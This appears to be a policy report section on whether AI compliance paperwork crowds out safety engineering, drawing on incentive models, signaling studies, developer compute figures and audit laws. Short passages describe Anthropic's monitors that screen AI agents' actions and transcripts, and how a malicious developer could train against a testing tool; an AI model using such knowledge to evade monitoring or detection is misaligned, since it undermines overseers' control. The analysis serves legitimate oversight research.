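Customers can't directly reward engineering that nobody outside the developer can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that when the two tasks are substitutes, customers can still encourage engineering by paying less for the measured task. In the illustration, if risk plays no part, their formula sets the payment for a unit of paperwork at its value to outsiders, plus the value of any engineering it adds or minus the value of any it displaces. Suppose that a unit of paperwork and a unit of engineering are each worth 2 to outsiders, on top of what the developer gains. With *k* = 0.5, each extra unit of paperwork displaces half a unit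 of engineering, which is worth 1, so outsiders should pay only 1 for the paperwork. With *k* = −0.5, each extra unit of paperwork adds half a unit of engineering, so they should pay 3. In that case they should pay 1 even for a document with no value of its own.

However, cutting the reward for paperwork can raise the developer's engineering only to *w*ₑ, the level that its own losses justify, even if it stops doing paperwork entirely. If most of the harm falls on others, as in the earlier externality example, that level is still too low for society. If *w*ₑ is zero, customers who stop paying for paperwork will get no engineering either.

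Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to pay a fixed wage relies on a similar assumption, that people will do a certain amount of good work without a bonus. They consider a homeowner who can check whether a contractor finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, the homeowner should pay a flat fee with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk.

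Another approach is to restrict the activity that competes for attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom interpret some rigid bureaucratic rules as a reasonable way to do this when an employer can't measure the work it most wants. Similarly, a group of hospitals could agree to accept one shared security report, so that the developer no longer has to answer a separate questionnaire for each.

An employer can also split the work between two employees. In the model, the best arrangement gives one the easily measured tasks, with strong rewards, and the other the remaining tasks. A developer with a separate compliance department does roughly this. The split protects the engineers' time, although the two departments may still compete for money. But Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis of job design leaves out any benefit from having the same person do related tasks. A developer could lose that benefit if the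 people who write the risk assessment no longer work with those who could fix the hazards.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence that fits their theory but comes from a very different setting. Studies of the electronics industry found that firms tended to employ their own salespeople rather than use independent agents when they had difficulty measuring each person's sales. Holmstrom and Milgrom offer two separate explanations for this pattern, but neither establishes whether an AI developer's compliance work competes with its engineering.

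### When a document separates careful firms from careless ones

Customers have a reason to reward paperwork if it helps them recognize a careful supplier. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when a credential can help an employer identify capable applicants. The credential has to be harder for less capable applicants to obtain. If it is equally hard for everyone, applicants offered the same reward will all make the same choice, and the employer will learn nothing from it.

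Spence's numerical example also applies to developers. Suppose a hospital values a careless developer's tool at 1 and a careful developer's tool at 2, but can't tell them apart. A unit of documentation costs the careless developer 1 and the careful one 0.5, because the careful developer can draw on existing test results and records. The hospital pays 2 to any developer with at least *y* units of documentation and 1 to the rest.

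Reaching the threshold *y* earns either developer an extra 1. The careless developer would spend *y* to reach it, so it won't try if *y* is more than 1. The careful developer would spend only *y*/2, so it will reach the threshold if *y* is less than 2. Therefore, if the threshold is between 1 and 2, only the careful developer reaches it.

The documents in this example distinguish careful developers from careless ones without making anyone more careful, and this sorting can cost more than it is worth. Suppose a quarter of developers are careless. Without documents, the hospital would pay every developer the average value, 1.75. With a threshold of 1.5, careful developers receive 2 but spend 0.75 on documentation, leaving them with 1.25, and careless developers receive 1, so both groups are worse off. The hospital gains nothing, since it pays what the tools are worth to it with or without documents.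 Yet no careful developer can stop writing documents on its own, because the hospital would then assume it was careless and pay it 1. The sorting would be worth something if the hospital used it to keep careless developers' tools away from dangerous tasks.

Companies may put too much into visible acts of responsibility even when some of them sincerely care about being responsible. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) summarizes a 2010 distinction by the economists Bénabou and Tirole between acting responsibly out of conviction, for material gain and for reputation. When an audience judges companies only by their visible acts, those acts can take priority over effort nobody sees.

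### What happens when AI makes documents cheap

A language model can write a risk policy for a developer that has never assessed a risk. In Spence's example, suppose AI cuts the cost of documentation by 90% for both kinds of developer. Reaching a threshold of 1.5 now costs the careless developer only 0.15, so both kinds reach it and the hospital can no longer tell them apart. The hospital could separate them again by raising the threshold to between 10 and 20, but it would then have about ten times as much to read, and careful developers would spend as much as they did before AI. If AI makes documents cost the same for both kinds, no threshold separates them.

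Workers on the online labor market Freelancer.com send a short proposal with each bid, and in April 2023 the platform gave some of them a tool that writes these proposals. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how closely proposals for coding jobs matched the employer's request. Before language models came into wide use, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation more closely raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Workers who sent better-tailored proposals were also more likely to finish the job successfully. Once language models were in wide use, employers put much less weight on tailoring, and it no longer predicted success.

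Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform using nearly six million bids for work in web programming and internet marketing. After the tool's launch, the correlation between tailoring and hearing back from an employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, which makes sense because employers couldn't tell them apart from the others. The fall was larger among employers who had recently hired for similar work. Workers who had previously written the best-tailored letters gained the least from the tool, so the differences employers had relied on shrank.

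Employers then relied more on workers' reputation scores, which summarize their past work on the platform and are harder to fake. The correlation between these scores and callbacks rose by 22%. Reputation may be a poor replacement, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that the characteristics employers could observe, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Relying on reputation also favors established workers over newcomers, and hospitals that stop trusting documents might similarly favor developers they have already heard of.

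The amount of harm caused by losing this signal is less clear. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market with no informative proposals and found that employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Total gains from trade fell by only 1%, partly because workers no longer spent time writing proposals and the less able ones charged less. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages, a result they consider preliminary. A badly built website mostly harms the person who ordered it, so these findings are weak evidence that losses would also be small for a tool whose errors harm patients.

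Compliance artifacts also differ from cover letters because an outsider has checked some of them. AI makes it easy to describe a test, but someone still has to run it, and a careless developer still risks failing. A document should remain informative if the reader can check that the work it describes was done. Well-written policies that don't reflect any actual work are likely to lose their value first.

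### The case for automated compliance

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* they agree that cheaper compliance may ease the hardest trade-off in that debate. Strict early rules could hold back useful technology, and lenient or late ones could allow preventable harm. If AI does much of the compliance work, the same level of safety costs less, so a country gives up less innovation to get it.

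They count both administrative costs, such as producing paperwork, and substantive costs, such as redesigning a product, as compliance costs. They cite an estimate that regulation-related tasks account for 1.34% of the average American firm's labor costs. They expect AI agents to compile transparency reports, track changes in the law, train staff and correspond with regulators. Agents could also test models for dangerous abilities, search them for weaknesses and help defend them against theft. Some costs would remain, because software can't guard a data center's doors, some tests need human testers, and automation can't shorten a mandatory six-month wait before a model's release.

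Much of this list is safety engineering, since searching a model for weaknesses can reduce harm even if no outsider reads the results. The argument is strongest for this kind of work, because a developer has a reason to do more engineering when it gets cheaper, regardless of any change in the paperwork.

In the two-task example, using AI for the paperwork itself can either reduce or increase engineering. Suppose *k* = 0.5, both rewards are 1, and AI halves the cost of paperwork taken alone, from *p*²/2 to *p*²/4. The developer then triples its paperwork from 0.67 to 2, and its engineering falls from 0.67 to zero, because each document still pleases customers and still interrupts the engineers. If AI instead takes over the work the engineers used to do for compliance, so that *k* falls to zero, engineering rises to 1. Lower compliance costs therefore help engineering only if they free the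 people and money it needs. That is more likely when the law fixes how much paperwork a developer must do. O'Keefe and Frazier do compare costs at a constant level of regulation, but customers who want to tell suppliers apart may ask for more documents when they cost less to produce.

Their main proposal is an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a rule until AI can handle most of the work of complying. For example, they imagine a law against the unauthorized export of models that would help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. It would come into force a month after the commerce secretary found that an automated tool could identify such models for at most $10,000 each, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% (all of these figures are placeholders). A trigger like this would limit costs for both small and large developers, and software companies would know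 that a market for compliance tools was coming.

The risky models may arrive before the tool does, leaving the public unprotected in the meantime. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge this danger and say that the value of a trigger depends on whether policymakers are more afraid of acting too early or too late. They also note that a malicious developer could use the testing tool as a training signal to build the kind of model the law is meant to control.

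A further proposal would reward firms for using approved compliance tools, such as with fewer inspections or a presumption that they had followed the rules. Getting a clean result from the tool would then become another measurable task. A firm might learn to do this by giving the tool incomplete information. O'Keefe and Frazier would deny protection to any firm that did, but detecting it would still require somebody to look at records the firm hadn't selected. O'Keefe and Frazier call their overall claim "fairly modest", since they argue only that AI will reduce the cost of complying with some rules.

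### A developer, a locked-in deployer and a regulator

Burnat and Davidson built a game to show how a developer can settle into proxy compliance. The customers' minimum documentation requirement, the penalties, the strength of independent audits and the cost of changing supplier are all given at the start. The game then has three stages:

1. The developer chooses its auditability *t*, meaning how much others can check through its records, documents and terms of access. It also chooses its amount of safety engineering *e*.
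2. The deployer sees both choices. It buys the system if *t* meets the minimum, and then decides how much monitoring *m* to do.
3. Harm either occurs or doesn't. If there is usable evidence of harm, the regulator can penalize the developer.

In their worked example the probability of harm is 0.6 − *e*, so engineering of 0.6 prevents all harm. The probability of usable evidence is 1 − exp(−*t* − *m*), which rises with both auditability and monitoring. The developer earns a fixed benefit from the sale and subtracts three costs:

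*t*²/2 + *e*²/2 + (0.6 − *e*) × (probability of evidence + *D*).

The first two terms are the costs of auditability and engineering. The third is the expected penalty, where *D* is the extra exposure from independent audits. The deployer pays *m*²/2 for monitoring and bears the harm, but it can recover part of its loss when there is evidence. Lock-in reduces what it can recover. If *s* is the cost of switching supplier, the recoverable share is 1/(1 + *s*), so the share falls from half when *s* = 1 to a tenth when *s* = 9.

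The developer never goes above the minimum level of auditability, because meeting the minimum is enough to make the sale, and any further openness costs money and makes harm easier to prove. The deployer would monitor a little less if the developer were more open, but harm would still be easier to prove.

Engineering depends on how likely the developer is to face a penalty. It also brings a smaller private benefit, since a deployer with a safer system monitors less and so produces less evidence. Lock-in weakens these incentives indirectly. A deployer that can't credibly threaten to leave or demand compensation has little use for evidence, so it monitors less. Penalties then become less likely, and the developer does less engineering. With a minimum auditability of 0.2, the results are:

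| Setting | Switching cost *s* | Audit exposure *D* | Monitoring | Engineering | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no independent audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

Monitoring falls to zero in the last row because no harm remains to look for. In this example, audit exposure of about 0.42 eliminates harm at any level of lock-in, so the last row's result doesn't require both reforms. By contrast, solving the same equations with no switching cost still leaves expected harm at about 0.21. Easier switching also makes the deployer spend more on monitoring, so Burnat and Davidson don't claim that it always benefits society.

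Burnat and Davidson consider four policy levers. Portability, such as standard interfaces and exportable data, lowers the switching cost. Independent audit rights raise *D* directly. Mandatory incident reporting gives the regulator evidence that doesn't depend on what the developer chooses to disclose. Outcome-linked liability makes the developer pay when harm occurs, whatever its records show. Burnat and Davidson call audit rights the strongest single lever in the model. But audits, reporting and liability are all simply added into the developer's decision, so 0.42 of any of them would have the same effect in the example. A government therefore can't use the model to work out which of the three would be easiest to make work, which is most of what it would want to know.

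Existing European law matches these levers only loosely. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but Burnat and Davidson note that a reporting duty achieves little if its scope is narrow, firms underreport or nobody follows up. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software and doesn't require proof of fault, but claimants still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, so the liability it imposes is weaker than liability that follows from harm alone. Audits add very little real exposure when auditors share the developer's interest in looking rigorous.

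In the game, full compliance can coexist with weak engineering, but paperwork doesn't cause the weakness. Auditability and engineering have separate costs, with no equivalent of the *kpe* term in the two-task example, so neither crowds out the other. The developer underinvests in engineering because it escapes the penalty whenever evidence is missing. With high lock-in, evidence appears only about a fifth of the time.

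Requiring more documentation improves safety in this model. If the minimum doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 and lock-in stays high, expected harm falls to about 0.25, slightly lower than with the easier switching in the table. But the extra documentation costs money, and at a minimum of 0.92, which is enough to eliminate harm, it would cost more than the harm it prevented. These results assume that the documents help someone prove harm. If they don't, the requirement would waste the developer's money without changing its engineering.

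Adding a shared cost, *kte*, to the game models crowding out. More documentation then takes engineers' time but also makes penalties more likely. When the deployer is completely locked in and does no monitoring, more documentation reduces engineering only if *k* is greater than exp(−*t*), which is 0.82 at the original minimum. So even documents that compete heavily for engineers' time could increase engineering if they expose the developer to real penalties. A policy document that doesn't expose the developer to any penalty would reduce engineering at any positive *k*.

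The model also assumes that the deployer buys whenever the documentation meets the minimum, even though it can see how much engineering the developer has done. A hospital that knew a tool was unsafe might refuse it or offer less money, and in Tsoy's model this is what gives the developer a reason to invest. Burnat and Davidson's assumption is plausible where a purchasing office must follow a checklist, but less so where clinicians test the tool and can veto the purchase. Their game also has only one developer and one round, so the developer can't lose future sales because of a bad reputation.

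Burnat and Davidson use illustrative numbers that are not calibrated to any industry, but they make testable predictions. As deployers become more dependent on one supplier, documentation should stay about the same while monitoring and engineering decline. When outsiders gain independent access, the gap between the performance a developer reports and the performance others measure should narrow. Burnat and Davidson suggest following deployers that switch providers, or comparing similar sectors that adopt a requirement at different times. Simply comparing strict and lenient sectors could mislead, since the strict ones may have demanded more documents because their systems were more dangerous.

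## What is known about spending by AI developers and deployers

To test directly whether paperwork crowds out safety engineering, researchers would need to track spending on both at the same companies as the demand for documents changed. Very little of this information is public. The most specific figure covers one developer's safety research during one week of July 2026. Most of the others combine safety with all other research, and none of them includes compliance work.

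### One week at Anthropic

Anthropic estimated that about 6% of the computing power, or compute, it used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20 went to safety work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026. The economist Li Gan points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) that the estimate relies on best-effort labels.

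Anthropic considers the 6% figure conservative, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The figure excludes work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the compute used to run safety classifiers, which screen for misuse. Anthropic also said that safety research often needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute is a poor guide to total effort. Counting safety staff would partly correct for this, but people who do both safety and capability work are hard to classify, and a headcount gives a researcher with ten thousand chips the same weight as one with ten.

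News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. IT之家 describes it as the safety share of the research that relies on AI, which would mean that this research focuses more on safety than Anthropic's research as a whole. EconoTimes describes it as the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven work, which would make it unrelated to safety.

Safety's share of research can also miss engineering that protects systems already in use. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has a system that checks its AI agents' actions before they happen, and that in August 2026 it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion actions. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and the 50 or so most urgent go to human reviewers. These figures show how much monitoring Anthropic does, but not what it costs.

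Anthropic published compute figures partly because compute is among the easiest research inputs to verify, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators track such figures from inside the company. Repeated measurements would be much more useful than a single week's figures, because they could show whether the share changes when a new rule takes effect.

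### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus for a stock market listing, made public on October 26, 2026, contains a good deal about total spending. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that compute was the company's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 against revenue of $11.6 billion.

Gan calculated from the financial statements that serving paying customers accounted for at most 38% of this compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest includes research, model development, internal use and free users. This split doesn't separate safety from other research, so Gan had to return to the one-week estimate for a safety share. Anthropic wrote in the filing that it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", which suggests that it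 keeps no regular account of safety compute.

A small share of spending can still be a large amount of money. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If 73% of the recent spending went to research and 6% of that to safety, safety research used roughly $430 million of compute in three months, about as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2023. The calculation is crude because the 73% includes free users and internal use, and the week in July may not have been typical.

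Some safety costs do not appear as spending. Anthropic told investors that it has postponed releases and initially restricted access to some models to give its safety measures time to catch up. The cost of a delay is mostly lost revenue, so a company that delays a launch for a month may spend no more on safety than one that launches on time.

A company may also want to appear generous with safety spending to regulators but careful with money to shareholders. After reading Anthropic's filing, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company was playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety.

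### Research compute at other developers

The research organization Epoch AI estimates how OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI divide their compute among research, training and inference, which means running finished models (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*). The estimates cover the compute each developer uses, including rented capacity, rather than the compute it owns (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026).

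Gan compares several Epoch estimates with the bounds from Anthropic's filing:

| Developer and period | Share of compute spending | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 75% | Research and development |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% | Research and development |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% | Research and development |
| Anthropic, 2025 | At least 62% | Everything except paying customers |
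| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 73% | Everything except paying customers |

All of these shares include some safety work. The fall at OpenAI could have come with more safety research, less of it or no change.

Gan modeled whether capability research or customers should give up compute if a developer does more safety research. In the model, the developer's AI advances over 18 months from automating coding to outperforming top human experts, and safety research builds knowledge that reduces the chance of losing control of it. Gan needed a starting split of compute and assumed 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. The 5% is fairly close to what Anthropic's figures imply.

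Half of the initial rate of safety learning comes from studying models already in use, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute used for safety, so raising that share from 5% to 14.8% speeds up learning by only about 36%. If the extra compute is taken from serving customers, they lose 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 58%. Doing most of the extra safety research early lowers it to 51%.

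Gan took the 75% from a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the productivity of safety research to another of the group's judgments. If the starting risk is 25%, the early-spending plan lowers it to 14%. Gan also sets in advance how much service customers may lose. The model can therefore illustrate what more safety research might achieve, but it can't establish that 5% is too little.

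Gan's analysis does show why better spending data would matter. With the same limit on customers' losses, Gan finds that the extra compute should come from capability research if that research takes more than 64% of the total, and from customers if it takes less than about 42%. Between those figures, the answer depends on how much of the compute freed at the end of the 18 months customers could use. Anthropic's bounds of 62% and 73% fall on either side of 64%. Gan concludes that the 2026 accounts favor slowing capability research, but concedes that the true research share may be below 64% because the bound also counts free users and internal use.

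### Counting safety publications

Another substitute is to count what developers publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. A language model used only each item's title to estimate the probability that it concerned safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

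The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. Finke suggests that Anthropic may have done as much safety research as ever while its product teams published more. The samples are also small. OpenAI averages about six posts a year, so reclassifying one can change a year's share by about 17 percentage points. Even at 90% confidence, the companies' intervals overlap or nearly overlap.

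Finke thinks the analysis's biggest fault is that it counts every item equally, although a blog post and a paper represent very different amounts of work. In a version posted with readers' comments, Finke says the result accurately measures something, but that its connection to the quantity of interest is dubious. One commenter noticed that the count missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which would make Anthropic's safety share look too low. Another pointed out that DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its language models, and that developers rarely publish work that makes frontier models more capable. Because the count leaves out that unpublished work, it probably makes safety look like a larger part of research than it is.

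Publications are also hard to use as a measure when comparing safety engineering with paperwork, because they show only work that outsiders can see. A developer that moved staff from access control to writing safety papers would score better.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to give a new team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to work on superalignment, the problem of keeping AI much smarter than people under control. The pledge excluded compute secured later, though people often remember it as a promise of a fifth of all OpenAI's compute. Josh You finds that OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year. If its compute grew at that rate, 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 1% of the total three years later.

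OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share. OpenAI had not published a schedule for delivering the compute or a record of how much the team used, so outsiders could not check the pledge while the team existed.

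### Why the two kinds of spending are hard to count

Suppose a developer spends $1 million testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon, and $50,000 describing the results in a regulatory filing. Compliance cost $50,000 if engineers would have run the test anyway to decide on a release, but $1,050,000 if they ran it only because the regulator asked, even if they later used the results to fix a fault. The accounts would be identical in both cases, so dividing the money between safety engineering and compliance requires knowing what the developer would have done without the rule.

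Safety research is similarly hard to separate from capability research, because one experiment can serve both. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers log every computing job, sort the jobs using both AI and human judgment, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. Each report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects not classed as capability research, so readers could judge whether they were sorted correctly.

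Dean and Larsen want to verify a slowdown in AI development, so they count any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would likewise rather label harmless work as capability research than miss some capability research. They consider the boundary too fuzzy to classify all work correctly. These choices are sensible for policing a slowdown, but using them to measure spending would understate how much a developer spends on making its systems safer.

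Dean and Larsen think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if a developer tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could be as large as everything Anthropic labeled as safety research. They also warn that once the totals matter, developers may misclassify capability work as safety work without intending to deceive anyone. Publishing a safety share would then have the same weakness as the paperwork in the two-task model, because it would reward developers for what they can label as safety.

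In Gan's model, a regulator would gain more from learning whether safety work advances capability than from learning whether it is unusually unproductive. Gan tested fixed rules for dividing compute under 13 assumptions about how safety research works. In the ten where safety work didn't advance capability, choosing a rule in advance added at most 0.15 percentage points of catastrophe risk at the 11.5% limit. Where safety work did advance capability and customers could use all the compute freed at the end, choosing in advance could add nearly 6 points.

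### What deployers spend

All of these figures concern developers. Even complete accounts from the hospital with the summarizing tool might have no figure for AI safety or AI compliance, because the work is spread across departments. The clinicians who compare summaries with patients' notes are on the medical payroll, the staff who restrict access to records belong to the computing department, and a lawyer may fill in the impact assessment.

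O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate of regulatory labor costs, but it covers every kind of regulation and has no matching figure for safety engineering. A survey of deployers would be more useful if it asked separately for the hours spent on the risk register and on the monthly checks, since an "AI governance budget" could include both. It would also need to repeat the questions after a change in what customers or regulators require. The survey's sponsor would matter too, because a company that sells compliance software benefits from a finding that businesses need more governance.

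### What the figures support

Research labeled as safety took 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week, though that was probably a large sum of money. Gan cites a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of compute and the other a share of budgets, and the 6% leaves out work that serves both safety and capability. The one-third figure was also a recommendation, not an estimate of the best level for society or for the firm. Without such an estimate, the spending figures can't establish underinvestment.

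The spending data for these developers include no figures for compliance, so any ratio of paperwork to engineering would be a guess. The data also can't show whether spending on one has grown at the expense of the other.

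## What AI disclosure rules, outside audits and insurance have produced so far

Disclosure laws and outside audits leave a public record, unlike company budgets. Such arrangements can reward a firm for producing a document, for evidence that an outsider gathers independently, or for reducing harm. Most of the AI rules now in force reward documents. Few researchers have checked whether firms changed their engineering as a result, and some of the rules make changes very hard to detect.

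### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer that uses such software to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor test it every year, post the results on its website and tell applicants about the software. These employers are mostly deployers, since they usually lease the software from a vendor.

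The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. The main result is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.3 can comply by posting the number, though the tool's use may still violate other laws.

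For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for employers' audits and notices to applicants in the autumn of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and job listings. They found audits posted by 18 of 391 employers and notices posted by 13. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

These numbers don't prove that any employer broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, and each employer decides for itself whether the rules apply. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might be waiting for an auditor, or might have posted the audit where nobody can find it. Wright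 and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" because an outsider can count only the employers that comply. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers posted fell below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that line. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit with low ratios for two groups before the students began their search. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers hide bad results, but a lawyer would have good reason to recommend it. The city's fines for a continuing violation are at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a posted ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more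 expensive discrimination case.

The auditors may not have good evidence either. Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to the vendor's software and training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The auditor also has a conflict of interest because the employer pays it. Researchers have tested this kind of conflict in another industry by randomizing auditors' pay.

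More audits appeared later, and Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 public reports, covering 116 audits, by early November 2024. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller examined the first two years of the city's enforcement and judged it "ineffective". The responsible department waits for complaints, but when the comptroller's staff called the city hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 posted audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. So even a law that requires only documents needs a regulator who reads them competently. The department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where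 appropriate.

Employers comply with Local Law 144 by producing a document, and in practice they do so only if they acknowledge that they need one. Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination or increased it. The one change in practice they heard of was at an employer that stopped using its tools for New York City jobs in order to comply. That may have protected some applicants, but it didn't require the vendor to fix anything. The law places its duties on the employer, although usually only the vendor can repair the tool.

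### Scores for what AI developers publish

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, report on safety and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, but nobody was responsible for checking whether they did.

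Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%.

A company earned no point for work it did not disclose. This matters most for the security of model weights, where the average score was only 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Weight security is also the commitment closest to safety engineering in the sense used here, and companies have a legitimate reason to keep its details from thieves. By contrast, all 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which also helps them advertise. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if companies favor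 work that outsiders can see, but a low security score could also mean that a company kept its security measures private.

Some points were easy to earn. Fourteen companies got full marks for helping people identify AI-made sound and images, although only eight of the 16 develop models that produce either. Meta received a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child sexual exploitation. The commitments were vague enough that the two people scoring each item initially agreed only 76% of the time.

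Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The first companies to sign also scored better than later signatories, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fit the commitments better. Large developers may also score higher because they have more people to write things up. The scores don't show what the companies would have done without the commitments, so Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report what they changed.

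Developers' safety frameworks, which describe how they intend to handle catastrophic risks, have scored worse. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded 12 of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other hazardous industries. The criteria cover how a developer identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Hardly any frameworks stated in numbers how much risk was acceptable, or specified which model abilities would make the developer pause.

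The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 kinds of disclosure about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score in its December 2025 edition was about 40 points, down from 58 in 2024, although the index had changed some of its questions and added companies. IBM got 95 points, while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14 each. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which is part of the index, gives OpenAI a point for naming the program that collects web pages for it and explaining how website owners can opt out. Checking whether the program honors those opt-outs would require running a website and monitoring the program's visits.

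All three exercises grade what developers publish, and none measures spending or safety. IBM's score of 95 doesn't show that its models are safer than Anthropic's, and the developer whose framework scored 8% could have excellent engineers who document their work poorly. The scores put some pressure on developers to publish more, but that helps safety only if somebody uses the new information or if a developer discovers while writing a framework that it has no plan.

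### California's SB 53

California has made some of these voluntary documents mandatory. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), SB 53 requires the developers of the most powerful models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects employees who blow the whistle. The law took effect in January 2026. Developers must normally report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and the largest developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

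A large developer can also violate SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework, which gives the framework more force than a voluntary promise. But SB 53 doesn't say how safe a model has to be, so a cautious lawyer would prefer a promise to run tests "as appropriate" over a promise to run them weekly. A developer that promises weekly tests and misses one is in more legal danger than one that made the vaguer promise.

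SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. An analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as much narrower. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against it.

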